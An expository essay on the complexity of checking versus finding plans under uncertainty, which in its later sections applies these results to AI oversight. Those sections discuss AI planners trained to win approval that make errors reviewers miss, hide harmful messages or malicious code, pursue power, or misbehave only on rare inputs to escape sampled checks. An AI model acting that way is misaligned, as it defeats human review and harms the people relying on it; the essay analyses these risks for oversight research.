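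| Plan form | Checking, compact | Finding, compact | Checking, listed | Finding, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | PP | NP^PP | PL | NP |
| Branching, no loops | PP | NP^PP | PL | NP |
| Looping | PSPACE | PSPACE | PL | NP |
| Order partly open, best order counts | NP^PP | NP^PP | NP | NP |
| Order partly open, average counts | PP | NP^PP | PP | NP |
| Order partly open, worst order counts | coNP^PP | NP^PP | coNP | NP |

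Each problem is complete for the class shown. PL is the version of PP for programs limited to logarithmic memory. It lies inside P, so every problem in it is tractable. coNP^PP is NP^PP with yes and no answers swapped.

In a branching plan, the next step can depend on what has happened so far. One of the sand castle plans in the paper calls for digging until there is a moat, up to three times, and then trying once to erect the castle. It succeeds with probability 0.46875 and uses 1.75 digs on average, so it succeeds more often than "dig, dig, erect" and takes fewer digs. Branching doesn't change the complexity class of either checking or finding a plan. The classes also stay the same if the plan includes random choices of steps, or if a compact description generates a huge number of branches, provided that each run remains short.

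In listed models, checking a plan is tractable because the reviewer can keep a running probability for every state. Finding a plan is still NP-complete. The proof uses a model that draws one clause of a formula at random. The plan then assigns a value to each variable in turn, and it reaches the goal if the drawn clause is true. Planning would be easy if the plan could have a separate branch for each clause, since satisfying one clause is trivial. But the size limit allows only one list of assignments, so a plan that succeeds with certainty has to satisfy every clause at once.

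Limiting plan size therefore makes the search easier in compact models but harder in listed models, where finding a plan of unrestricted size is only P-complete. In compact models, deciding whether a plan of any size exists is EXP-complete, meaning that it can provably require exponential time. With the limit, the complexity falls to PSPACE for looping plans and to NP^PP for plans without loops. Littman and colleagues conclude that programs for compact models should focus on finding small plans.

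*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) extended the comparison to more kinds of policies and model descriptions. A Markov decision process is a model in which actions have random effects and steps can earn rewards, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions in it. The paper proved almost all the problems complete for their complexity classes, which range from probabilistic logarithmic memory to exponential memory.

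### Loops

The looping plan "erect until the castle stands" succeeds with probability 1 if there is no time limit. Most looping plans are much harder to judge. In compact models, checking whether a looping plan succeeds with the required probability is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether such a plan exists.

The hardness proof takes an arbitrary program that uses a polynomial amount of memory and builds a model whose facts are the bits of that memory. The model's single action, "compute", runs one step of the program. A plan that repeats this action until the program accepts is one line long, but deciding whether the plan reaches the goal means deciding whether the program ever accepts. With 40 bits of memory, the program may run for about a trillion steps before accepting. Nothing in this model is random, so the loop alone makes the plan hard to check.

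The same model shows that finding a looping plan is at least as hard as checking one, because the model has only one action, and either repeating it works or no plan does. Finding is also no harder than checking, because a program can try all the short plans in turn and reuse the same memory for each. In terms of the general pattern, NP^PSPACE is the same class as PSPACE, which is also why finding was no harder than checking for Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo's goals about what could have happened.

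Loops do not have this effect in listed models. A looping plan can reach at most one situation for each pair of a state and a plan step, so checking stays in PL. Finding a plan is NP-complete in general, but tractable if the plan may have at least as many steps as the model has states or actions. The planner can then use linear programming to find the best action for each state and write the result as a plan. The sand castle problem has two actions, so a looping plan with one digging step and one erecting step can represent any rule that assigns an action to each state.

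### Plans that leave the order open

Planning programs have often left the order of some steps undecided so that they can postpone choosing it until it matters. Buridan, a planner for uncertain domains from the University of Washington, did this. The result is a partially ordered plan, which is a set of steps with some constraints on their order, such as "dig at least twice before the first attempt". Any sequence that respects the constraints is a way to carry out the plan, but some sequences can be more likely to succeed than others.

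In the sand castle example of such a plan, there are three digs and two attempts, and the constraints leave two possible sequences. "Dig, dig, dig, erect, erect" succeeds with probability 0.65625, and "dig, dig, erect, dig, erect" with probability 0.671875. Littman and colleagues consider three ways of assigning a single value to the plan:

- The optimistic reading takes the best sequence, which gives 0.671875.
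- The pessimistic reading takes the worst, which gives 0.65625.
- The average reading takes the mean over all permitted orderings of the individual steps. Four of the six orderings produce the worse sequence, so the mean is about 0.6615.

With θ = 0.66, the plan passes on the optimistic and average readings and fails on the pessimistic one.

On the optimistic reading, a reviewer has to decide whether some permitted order is good enough. The reviewer searches over orders as the planner searches over plans, and in compact models both tasks are NP^PP-complete. The gap between them disappears because the planner has left the reviewer to find a good order. If the planner has already found one, giving it to the reviewer would reduce the check to PP. An optimistic approval is also of limited practical use, because it holds only if whoever carries out the plan picks a good order.

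The pessimistic reading suits a cautious reviewer better because it guarantees the result whatever order people choose. In compact models, checking a plan under this reading is coNP^PP-complete, which puts it on the same level as finding a plan. Neither problem's complexity class is known to contain the other's, but a polynomial-time method for either problem would yield one for the other.

Under the average reading in listed models, checking a plan is PP-complete, while finding one is only NP-complete. PP contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, so checking is probably harder than finding here, which reverses the usual relation.

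Littman and colleagues again start from MAJSAT to prove that checking is this hard. They build a partially ordered plan whose steps assign values to a formula's variables, and they leave the order almost completely open. Some orderings encode a truth assignment, and the others are scrambled. The model is built so that a scrambled ordering succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. An ordering that encodes an assignment succeeds with certainty if the assignment satisfies the formula and fails otherwise. The average success probability over all orderings is therefore above 1/2 exactly when a majority of assignments satisfy the formula. The model is small enough to list every state, and the success probability of any single ordering is easy to compute. The difficulty comes from the number of orderings, which is 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², for a plan with 30 unordered steps.

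The planner never has to compute this average. If a partially ordered plan has an average value above θ, at least one of its orderings has a value above θ, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. That ordering is a fully ordered plan. Conversely, every fully ordered plan counts as a partially ordered plan that permits only one sequence, so it has the same value on all three readings. A suitable partially ordered plan therefore exists exactly when a suitable fully ordered plan does, and the planner can search only fully ordered plans, which are easy to evaluate in a listed model. The reviewer can't do the same, because they have to evaluate the average of a plan someone else chose.

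The previous section's method for turning a checking problem into a finding problem does not work here, because no step counter can force a planner to leave the order of steps open. A planner asked to reproduce a partially ordered plan would pick the best ordering and report its value instead of the average over all orderings.

Checking is therefore harder than finding only when the reviewer must accept plans in any form. If the reviewer can require a fully ordered plan, checking is again the easier task, and a suitable plan can still be found because a fully ordered one exists whenever a partially ordered one does. In compact models, the average reading doesn't cause this reversal, because checking is already PP-complete for fixed sequences and averaging over orders only adds another source of randomness to the count.

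Researchers had already found a similar reversal without probabilities. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, studied temporal projection, the task of working out the consequences of a set of events. Earlier researchers had treated projection as the basis of both planning and validation, and expected those tasks to be hard for the same reasons. With partially ordered events, one simple case of projection turned out to be harder than conjectured. In an earlier paper, Nebel and Bäckström had found that planning is tractable in a severely restricted case where projection is hard, and that validation is tractable for a broad class of unconditional plans. When the order of events isn't fixed, it is therefore hard to predict everything that will follow from a plan, but a reviewer may not need to predict everything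 to approve it.

### When the score is the hard part

In some recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, evaluation is the bottleneck for a different reason. The requirement is complicated, even though the plan's form is simple and the model is small.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) analyses an agent that gets K attempts at a task and receives the score of the best one. Developers often measure language models this way on mathematics and programming problems. Suppose a safe action almost always earns 1/2, and a risky one earns 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. With two attempts, the best score averages about 0.5 if the agent plays safe twice, 0.4375 if it takes the risk twice, and about 0.625 if it tries each action once. The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent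 has already scored.

Choosing the exactly optimal action is NP-hard under this rule, whereas it takes polynomial time when the score is the ordinary expected reward. It remains NP-hard with only two attempts and a constant number of policies to choose from. Poiani and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in computing the value of a given policy, since there is hardly anything to search with so few candidates. They attribute the general difficulty to the number of possible totals. If step h can add either 0 or 2⁻ʰ to the score, H steps can produce 2ᴴ different totals, and a checker may have to distinguish all of them even though the model has few states.

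*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) considers requirements on a quantile of the total reward, for example that the reward should stay at or below some level c with probability at least τ. Checking such a requirement exactly is PP-hard even for a fixed policy in a model with two states and one action. Since a single action leaves no choice to make, finding a policy is PP-hard for the same reason.

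For the best-of-K score, finding an optimal policy is hard only when very small differences in value matter. The hardness proof relies on policies whose values differ by an exponentially small amount. Poiani and colleagues show that a planner that accepts a loss of up to ε can round all rewards to a grid and compute a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the model.

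## Whether the gap between the classes is proved

No one has proved that either residual gap exists. Finding a conformant plan may be no harder than checking one, and the same is true of probabilistic plans. Each claim about the four tasks is equivalent to a conjecture about complexity classes:

| Claim | Equivalent conjecture |
|---|---|
| Checking a conformant plan is intractable | P ≠ NP |
| Finding a conformant plan is intractable | P ≠ NP |
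| Finding a conformant plan is in a higher class than checking one | NP ≠ coNP |
| Checking a probabilistic plan is intractable | P ≠ PP |
| Finding a probabilistic plan is intractable | P ≠ PP |
| Finding a probabilistic plan is in a higher class than checking one | PP ≠ NP^PP |

Most theorists believe all four conjectures. P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PP, because PP contains NP, but it is not known to imply either of the conjectures about gaps.

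The difference is proved in only one case, conformant plans with no limit on length. Checking them is coNP-complete and finding them is EXPSPACE-complete. Every coNP problem can be solved with polynomial memory, and programs with exponentially more memory can provably solve more problems. However, this comparison measures the two tasks against inputs of different sizes.

### When the conformant gap closes

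The classes coNP and Σ2P are equal exactly when NP and coNP are equal. The proof takes a few lines.

If NP = coNP, then Σ2P is equal to both. A Σ2P question asks whether there is an x such that a quick check R(x, y) succeeds for every y. Once x is fixed, whether R(x, y) succeeds for every y is a coNP question. By assumption it is also an NP question, so whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof z that a program can confirm with another quick check, R′(x, z). The original question then becomes whether there are an x and a z such that R′(x, z) succeeds, which is an NP question.

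If coNP = Σ2P, then every NP problem is in coNP, because Σ2P contains NP. Swapping yes and no answers then shows that every coNP problem is in NP, so NP = coNP.

In planning terms, x is the plan and z is a short proof that it works from every possible starting state. If NP = coNP, every valid conformant plan has such a proof, and a planner could guess the plan and its proof together. NP could equal coNP even if P ≠ NP. Checking a plan and finding one would then be intractable and equally hard, but review would be easier if the planner could find the proof and supply it with the plan, because a reviewer could check the proof in polynomial time.

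If P = NP, both conformant tasks become tractable. A program could decide "for all y, R(x, y)" in polynomial time. Deciding whether a suitable x exists would then be an NP problem, so it would be tractable too.

Even a proof that NP ≠ coNP would not show that finding a plan takes more than repeated checking. As far as anyone knows, Σ2P could still equal P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NP. In that case, a planner could find a plan by asking a perfect checker a polynomial number of questions. To rule this out, theorists would have to prove that Σ2P is larger than P^NP.

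### Why the probabilistic pair needs more

No one knows whether P = NP would make the probabilistic tasks tractable. If P = NP, a program could quickly find a run in which the plan succeeds, or one in which it fails, but whether the plan meets a threshold such as θ = 1/2 depends on how many runs succeed. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that, if P = NP, a program could quickly estimate this number to within a small percentage, but an estimate can't distinguish a plan that just meets the threshold from one that just misses it.

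P = PP would make all four tasks tractable. Checking a probabilistic plan would be in P by assumption. Because PP contains NP, P would also equal NP, which would put both conformant tasks in P. A polynomial-time program could replace the PP oracle in NP^PP, reducing that class to NP and therefore to P.

PP and NP^PP could also be equal without P = PP. The earlier argument about swapping yes and no answers doesn't help here, because PP stays the same under that swap. If most cases fail the quick check, most pass the opposite check, and a little padding handles ties.

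### Toda's theorem

The polynomial hierarchy contains every problem that can be stated as a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for all" clauses followed by a quick check. Toda's theorem places the whole hierarchy inside P^PP, the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for PP.

A program can also use such an oracle to count. If a plan involves 40 coin tosses, up to 2⁴⁰ cases may succeed. The program can find the exact number with 41 queries, checking whether it is above the middle of this range, then above the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Littman and colleagues therefore describe PP and #P, the class of counting problems, as equally powerful when used as oracles.

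Toda's proof first replaces each quantifier with a question about whether a count is odd or even. An even count could mean two successes or none, so the program adds random conditions that each discard about half the cases. If any case succeeds, a suitable number of conditions has a reasonable chance of leaving exactly one success, which makes the count odd. If none does, the count is always zero. Repeating this with new random conditions makes an error unlikely. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had introduced this method for a single "there is", and Toda extended it to the whole hierarchy. Each question in the hierarchy then becomes whether a certain count is odd for most random choices.

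The second part of the proof combines all the random choices into one count, using the polynomial

g(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³.

g(x) is a multiple of 4 when x is even and one less than a multiple of 4 when x is odd. Suppose three random choices have counts of 1, 2 and 3. Applying g gives 7, 80 and 351, which add up to 438. This is 2 less than a multiple of 4, so two of the three counts were odd. Applying g again replaces 4 with 16, then with 256 and so on, and this number is soon large enough to count the odd ones among exponentially many random choices. Sums and products of counts are also counts of larger collections of cases, so one counting question gives the total.

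PP itself contains coNP, but no one knows whether it contains Σ2P, because Toda's program may need to make many threshold queries to the oracle. If PP were inside some level of the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would have only finitely many distinct levels. Most theorists doubt this, so they expect PP to lie outside the hierarchy.

The theorem does not prove that any two of these classes differ, but it gives a reason to doubt that PP = NP^PP. NP^PP contains P^PP, which by the theorem contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. If PP and NP^PP were equal, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would therefore be in PP.

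### The algebraic version is proved

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Valiant proposed in the 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For a larger table, the permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them.

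If a table has a 1 where a robot can carry a parcel and a 0 where it can't, the table's permanent is the number of ways to give each robot a different parcel it can carry. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. The determinant can be computed in polynomial time because its signs allow a program to simplify the table row by row.

VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute using only addition and multiplication. The number of variables and the degree must also be polynomial. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest families in VNP.

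*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two lower bounds on the size of circuits for the permanent of an n × n table. Anthropic proved a bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both eventually exceed every polynomial, but slowly. If c = 1, Anthropic's bound is n² at n = 256 and reaches n³ only at about n = 134 million. The best known circuits have a size of about 2ⁿ.

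These proofs do not separate the classes used for planning, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can inspect individual bits, compare numbers and choose what to do next. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of the difference. Deciding whether a simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The corresponding algebraic problem is to decide whether a circuit computes anything other than zero, and a program can solve it quickly by trying random numbers.

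The closest counterpart to VP ≠ VNP for ordinary programs would be that shallow logical circuits of polynomial size can't solve counting problems. Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this. If someone proved the counterpart separately, P could still equal PP, because a polynomial-time program may need deeper circuits.

### Expectations for P versus NP

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on Computational Complexity. The conformant gap is therefore also unproved, since a proof that NP ≠ coNP would prove P ≠ NP. Similarly, a proof of the probabilistic gap would show that P ≠ PP, and in late November Fortnow still listed as open whether polynomial-time programs can count solutions.

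Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but Aaronson takes the possibility of an early proof more seriously. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, when no one understands why neural networks work as well as they do. A commenter on his post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The commenter also noted that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, which required ruling out every denser way of packing spheres.

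Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. He said a proof of P ≠ NP might soon follow, but that no one could say whether it would come the next day or in a year. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he described his shock at OpenAI's new proof that multiplying two n × n tables takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. He had never expected any lower limit above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

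Aaronson's evidence makes an early proof more plausible than it was a year ago. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that he failed to foresee AI systems finding proofs on their own. But the recent lower bounds apply to algebraic computation, and Fortnow objects that no one has a method for handling the full range of programs. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave both gaps unproved unless it also established one of the stronger conjectures.

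### What the classes leave out

Even if every conjecture in the table is true, a problem's class does not determine how fast its running time grows. Suppose the best way to check a plan with n unknown facts takes 2ⁿ steps. Adding n² irrelevant facts to the model makes its size N about n², so the same check now takes about 2^√N steps. The padded problem is still coNP-complete, but its running time grows much more slowly with input size.

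Theorists long used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to make more precise predictions. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause) needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

ETH implies bounds of this form for all four planning tasks, through the constructions in the previous sections. In the conformant case, a one-step plan reaches the goal whenever some clause is false, so it is valid exactly when the formula has no solution. Under ETH, checking it would therefore take at least 2^(cn) steps. In the coin-toss version with θ = 0, the plan passes exactly when the formula has a solution, which gives the same bound. Both bounds also apply to finding plans, because any problem of checking a fixed sequence can be translated into a finding problem. These exponential lower bounds do not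 show that finding takes longer than checking.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound on the running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed clause length and also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also solves the counting version.

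The refutation removes the premise from which theorists derived the planning bounds. It shows that the bounds are false for checking the one-step plans built from 3-SAT, but not that they are false for planning in general. A planner could find a plan in the x and y construction by running the new algorithm once for each setting of x, but with n bits in x this still takes up to 2ⁿ runs.

Most planning models also gain little, because translating them into 3-SAT adds variables. With 40 facts and a 30-step plan, the direct translation needs about 1,200 variables to record each fact after each step, although there are at most 2⁴⁰ starting states to try. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which the new algorithm does not speed up. Extending the speed-up to all of NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

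The new algorithm has no practical use for checking plans. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat the method that practical satisfiability solvers already use. He also notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or P could differ from NP while existing solvers handle most of the problems people care about.

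## Whether review needs checking to be easier or only affordable

A reviewer has limited time, whatever class the checking problem belongs to. Let V be the work needed to validate a proposed plan, G the work needed to generate one, and B the work the reviewer has time to do, all measured in the same unit, such as simulated steps. The reviewer can check a plan completely before approving it only if V ≤ B. The residual gap, if it exists, means that V is less than G in the worst case, but V can still be greater than B.

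The gap is therefore not sufficient for review, and it isn't necessary either. If G ≤ B, the reviewer can ignore the AI's plan and solve the problem from scratch, even if checking that plan would have been just as hard.

### Twenty steps and ten actions

Suppose the delivery robot needs a 20-step plan and has 10 actions to choose from at each step. At the start, 20 of the facts could each be true or false. An exhaustive check simulates the plan from each of the 2²⁰ possible starting states, which takes about 2 × 10⁷ simulated steps. An exhaustive search repeats that check for each of the 10²⁰ possible plans, which takes about 2 × 10²⁷ steps. With 100 unknown facts, checking even a single plan takes about 2.5 × 10³¹ steps.

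If the reviewer has one day to use a computer that simulates a billion steps per second, the budget B is about 8.6 × 10¹³ steps.

| Steps in the plan | Unknown facts | Time to check one plan | Time to find a plan | Possible within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.005 seconds | 9 minutes | Checking and finding |
| 20 | 20 | 0.02 seconds | 66 billion years | Checking only |
| 20 | 100 | 800 trillion years | 8 × 10³⁴ years | Neither |

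For both 20-step plans, finding the plan takes 10²⁰ times as much work as checking it. With 20 unknown facts, this gap lets the reviewer approve a plan they could never have found. With 100 unknown facts, it makes no practical difference. For the five-step plan, checking the plan instead of finding it saves the reviewer nine minutes.

The gap between checking and finding a plan affects what a reviewer can do only when V ≤ B < G, meaning the reviewer has enough computing time to check a plan but not to find one. For 20-step plans, this holds with up to 41 unknown facts. With more, a day is too short to check even one plan. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that limit to 51. With 20 unknown facts, the same computer would let the reviewer find plans of up to nine steps alone, instead of seven.

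If checking a plan took as many resources as finding one, no reviewer would have enough to check a plan but too few to find one. So checking must take fewer resources than finding for the AI to give reviewers plans that they can check but could not have found. The check does not have to be reliable for this.

The budget also has to cover plans the reviewer rejects. If one proposal in a hundred is valid, the reviewer can expect to examine about a hundred before accepting one, although bad plans often take less time because the check can stop at the first failure. Exhaustive search is the extreme case, in which every possible plan is a proposal. A good planner is useful because it spares the reviewer most of those checks.

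### What a capable planner spends

A capable planner may need much less than G. Suppose a robot has to clear 20 shelves, each of which may or may not hold a parcel. Reaching into every shelf in turn is an obvious plan that requires no search and takes little work to check. Since the shelves do not affect one another, a reviewer can consider each one with and without a parcel, which takes 40 short checks instead of a million full simulations.

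But a plan that was quick to find may still take a long time to check. An AI trained on millions of warehouse problems might propose a plan because it resembles earlier successful ones, without checking that it works from every starting state. If the plan depends on 100 unknown facts that affect one another, a reviewer who wants certainty has to do the work that the planner skipped. An exhaustive check would take 2.5 × 10³¹ steps, even if the planner found the plan in a minute.

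This is consistent with the complexity results, which apply to methods that find a valid plan whenever one exists and never return an invalid one. A planner that relies on resemblance guarantees neither, so the results don't show that an AI does more work to find a plan than a reviewer must do to check it.

### The dispute over the general rule

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people overgeneralise from P and NP when they conclude that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Problems in NP are by definition those whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson is only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. Wentworth considers this a much less impressive claim.

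His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a word and stop, but no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts. A commenter on the post gives an example where checking takes a finite amount of work. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 gives 10,403, but someone who receives only the product has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes. Factoring becomes far slower with larger primes, while multiplying stays quick.

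The second example is no longer hard if the two primes come with the number, because the checker then only has to multiply them. Another commenter makes this point about the halting example. In complexity theory, to verify means to check a supplied proof, so a reviewer can send back any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. A third points out that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it. The checker can ignore the proof and use the finder's method, just as a reviewer with G ≤ B can ignore the AI's plan.

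Checking an arbitrary proposal is not always easier than finding a solution. The exceptions in planning include an elaborate plan in a model where a single action would reach the goal, and some plans that leave the order of steps open.

Paul Christiano, who has long worked on how people could supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly, replied that most people's intuitions come from everyday life, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes very precise instruments. The person who asked for the pile can instead say "could you make it taller?"

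Wentworth objected that an adversary would avoid obvious borderline cases and look for proposals that the reviewer wrongly believes they have understood. The reviewer would see no reason to send those back. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, he expects almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating to AI.

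They also disagreed about secure software. Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and a defender has to examine everything. He expects AI to help by pointing out flaws, which people can then confirm, and asked for an example of a flaw that would be hard to confirm even after it was pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence that none exist, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested looking at a contest for obfuscated code. Christiano answered that he had looked at some results from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

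Another participant asked how finding and fixing one flaw after another could ever show that no flaws remain. Conformant plans raise the same problem, because a short proof can show that a plan fails, but nobody knows of short proofs that a plan works. One commenter compared the search for a hidden harmful message in a plan to a coNP problem. The same commenter suggested that deciding whether a plan's steps are the opening moves of an attempt to seize global power might be closer to PSPACE.

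Christiano's case for refusing doubtful plans is persuasive when the reviewer can recognise that a plan is too hard to check. Wentworth's objection applies when the reviewer relies on an incomplete check because it takes less effort and fits the available resources. A planner under pressure to gain approval may then produce plans that pass this check and still fail. How often that happens depends on the check and the planner, and can't be determined from complexity classes.

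### Easier and easy

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". Checking is easier than finding if V < G, and it is easy enough if V ≤ B. A refrigerator may have a defect that no shopper would notice, so checking refrigerators is not easy. Checking one can still be far easier than building one, and the defect gives shoppers no reason to build their own unless they could build a better one.

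Which comparison matters depends on what happens if the reviewer rejects the plan. If people would then have to make their own plan, the comparison with G is relevant, because a reviewer who lacks the resources to check a plan will usually also lack the resources to search fully for a better one. If they can leave the robot switched off, only the comparison with B matters. They can refuse every plan that would take too many resources to check, but they lose the work the robot would have done.

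People who can't fully check their own plans can still keep to actions they understand, and they don't choose their mistakes to escape notice. An AI trained to win approval, by contrast, may make the kind of errors that reviewers miss, so two plans with the same V can carry different risks.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, defends the general rule that checking work is easier than producing it, but treats affordability as a separate problem. He accepts that there are exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He is more concerned with whether the rule holds for the tasks people want to delegate, and he believes it does for academic research, including AI safety research.

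He also expects the tasks AI takes on to get harder faster than people get better at reliably evaluating them. In terms of the three costs, V rises and B stays roughly the same. Checking a plan could become unaffordable even if it always remained easier than finding one.

Leike's answer is to have AI do part of the evaluation, and he describes this in levels:

- At level one, people can evaluate the work reliably on their own.
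- At level two, they need an assistant, but the assistant only does tasks that people can evaluate alone.
- At level three, they need an assistant whose own work is at level two.

A large code base might be at level two, because people can't find all its bugs but can confirm the ones an assistant finds. An audience member compared the levels to the polynomial hierarchy.

The scheme reduces the person's share of V, provided they can trust the assistant with the rest. Leike considers it hard to know when that trust is justified. An AI might recognise better than its trainers that a task is above the level they can supervise, and then do anything. He also doubts that human institutions evaluate well at the higher levels, and gives economic policy as an example. Even so, he thinks level two would achieve a great deal, since it would include all safety research whose flaws people can confirm once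 someone points them out.

### From intractability to the failure of oversight

Unlike Leike, some researchers argue that reliable oversight of capable AI is impossible because checking it is intractable. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, starts from the premise that more capable systems can do more harm, so society will tolerate fewer errors from them. Yao argues that verifying that a system meets the permitted error rate becomes intractable as that rate approaches zero.

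The theorem behind this claim concerns policies, meaning rules that assign an output to each input. Yao starts from a formula with m variables, as in the hardness proof for conformant plans. The policy's output is safe exactly when the input makes the formula true, so deciding whether the policy is always safe is coNP-complete.

The theorem allows a small error rate ε, but only if ε is below 2⁻ᵐ. With 2ᵐ equally likely inputs, a single failure gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so this tolerance is equivalent to requiring no failures.

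The theorem does not support Yao's claim that an error rate of 10⁻⁹, given as an example of what high-stakes uses such as aviation require, falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. That range shrinks as the system becomes more complex. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer that runs a billion tests per second can try all 2²⁹ inputs in about half a second. For m = 100, the theorem covers only error rates below about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it does not show how hard it is to verify the rates that regulators might require.

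Yao also argues that safe systems are extremely rare, which would raise G rather than V. One of Yao's theorems is that robustly safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume among all possible settings of the network. The proof relies on the assumption that an arbitrarily small change can always push a network's safety margin below the required level. But Yao also treats the margin as continuous, so a network comfortably above the requirement would stay above it after a small enough change. In Yao's experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% met the chosen safety threshold, so picking such policies at random would find a safe one about every 270 attempts.

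Nayebi's results are about agreeing on goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models N participants, both people and AI systems, who exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their expectations for each objective differ by at most ε. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For ten objectives, two participants and ε = 1/1,000, this is about 400 bits apart from a constant factor, or as much information as 50 characters of text. The cost becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is exponential, for example if each of 2¹⁰⁰ states needs its own.

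The numbers are much larger for participants with limited computing power. In the revised version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates the number of operations for two participants who imitate ideal reasoners closely enough to pass a statistical test. Even with lenient tolerances, that number has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it does not show that every protocol is slow.

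The revised paper also proves a lower bound for protocols in which participants learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If those beliefs differ by a small amount ν, the participants may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they begin. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, as when the disagreement is about a very rare event. This is again a worst-case result, but it shows that oversight by sampling can miss rare disasters.

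Neither version shows that checking a plan takes more effort than reviewers can give. Nayebi assumes that each participant can evaluate any single state against an objective with a known amount of effort, much as someone can tell whether a robot has done its job without knowing how. The theorems do not cover the effort of checking a plan from every starting state. Nayebi also does not conclude that oversight must fail, and recommends using few objectives and concentrating oversight on the states where safety matters most.

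A companion paper by Nayebi, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), does address checking. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever fail to do so. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts, so predicting whether the agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem.

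The paper also claims that randomised methods can make checking tractable if the reviewer considers only a limited number of steps. This claim needs qualifying because the paper defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. An agent could toss 100 coins and misbehave only if the results satisfy a given formula. Deciding whether this agent is safe means deciding whether the formula has no solution, which is coNP-complete. Random tests can settle the question when violations are either absent or reasonably frequent, but they can't rule out a violation that occurs once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

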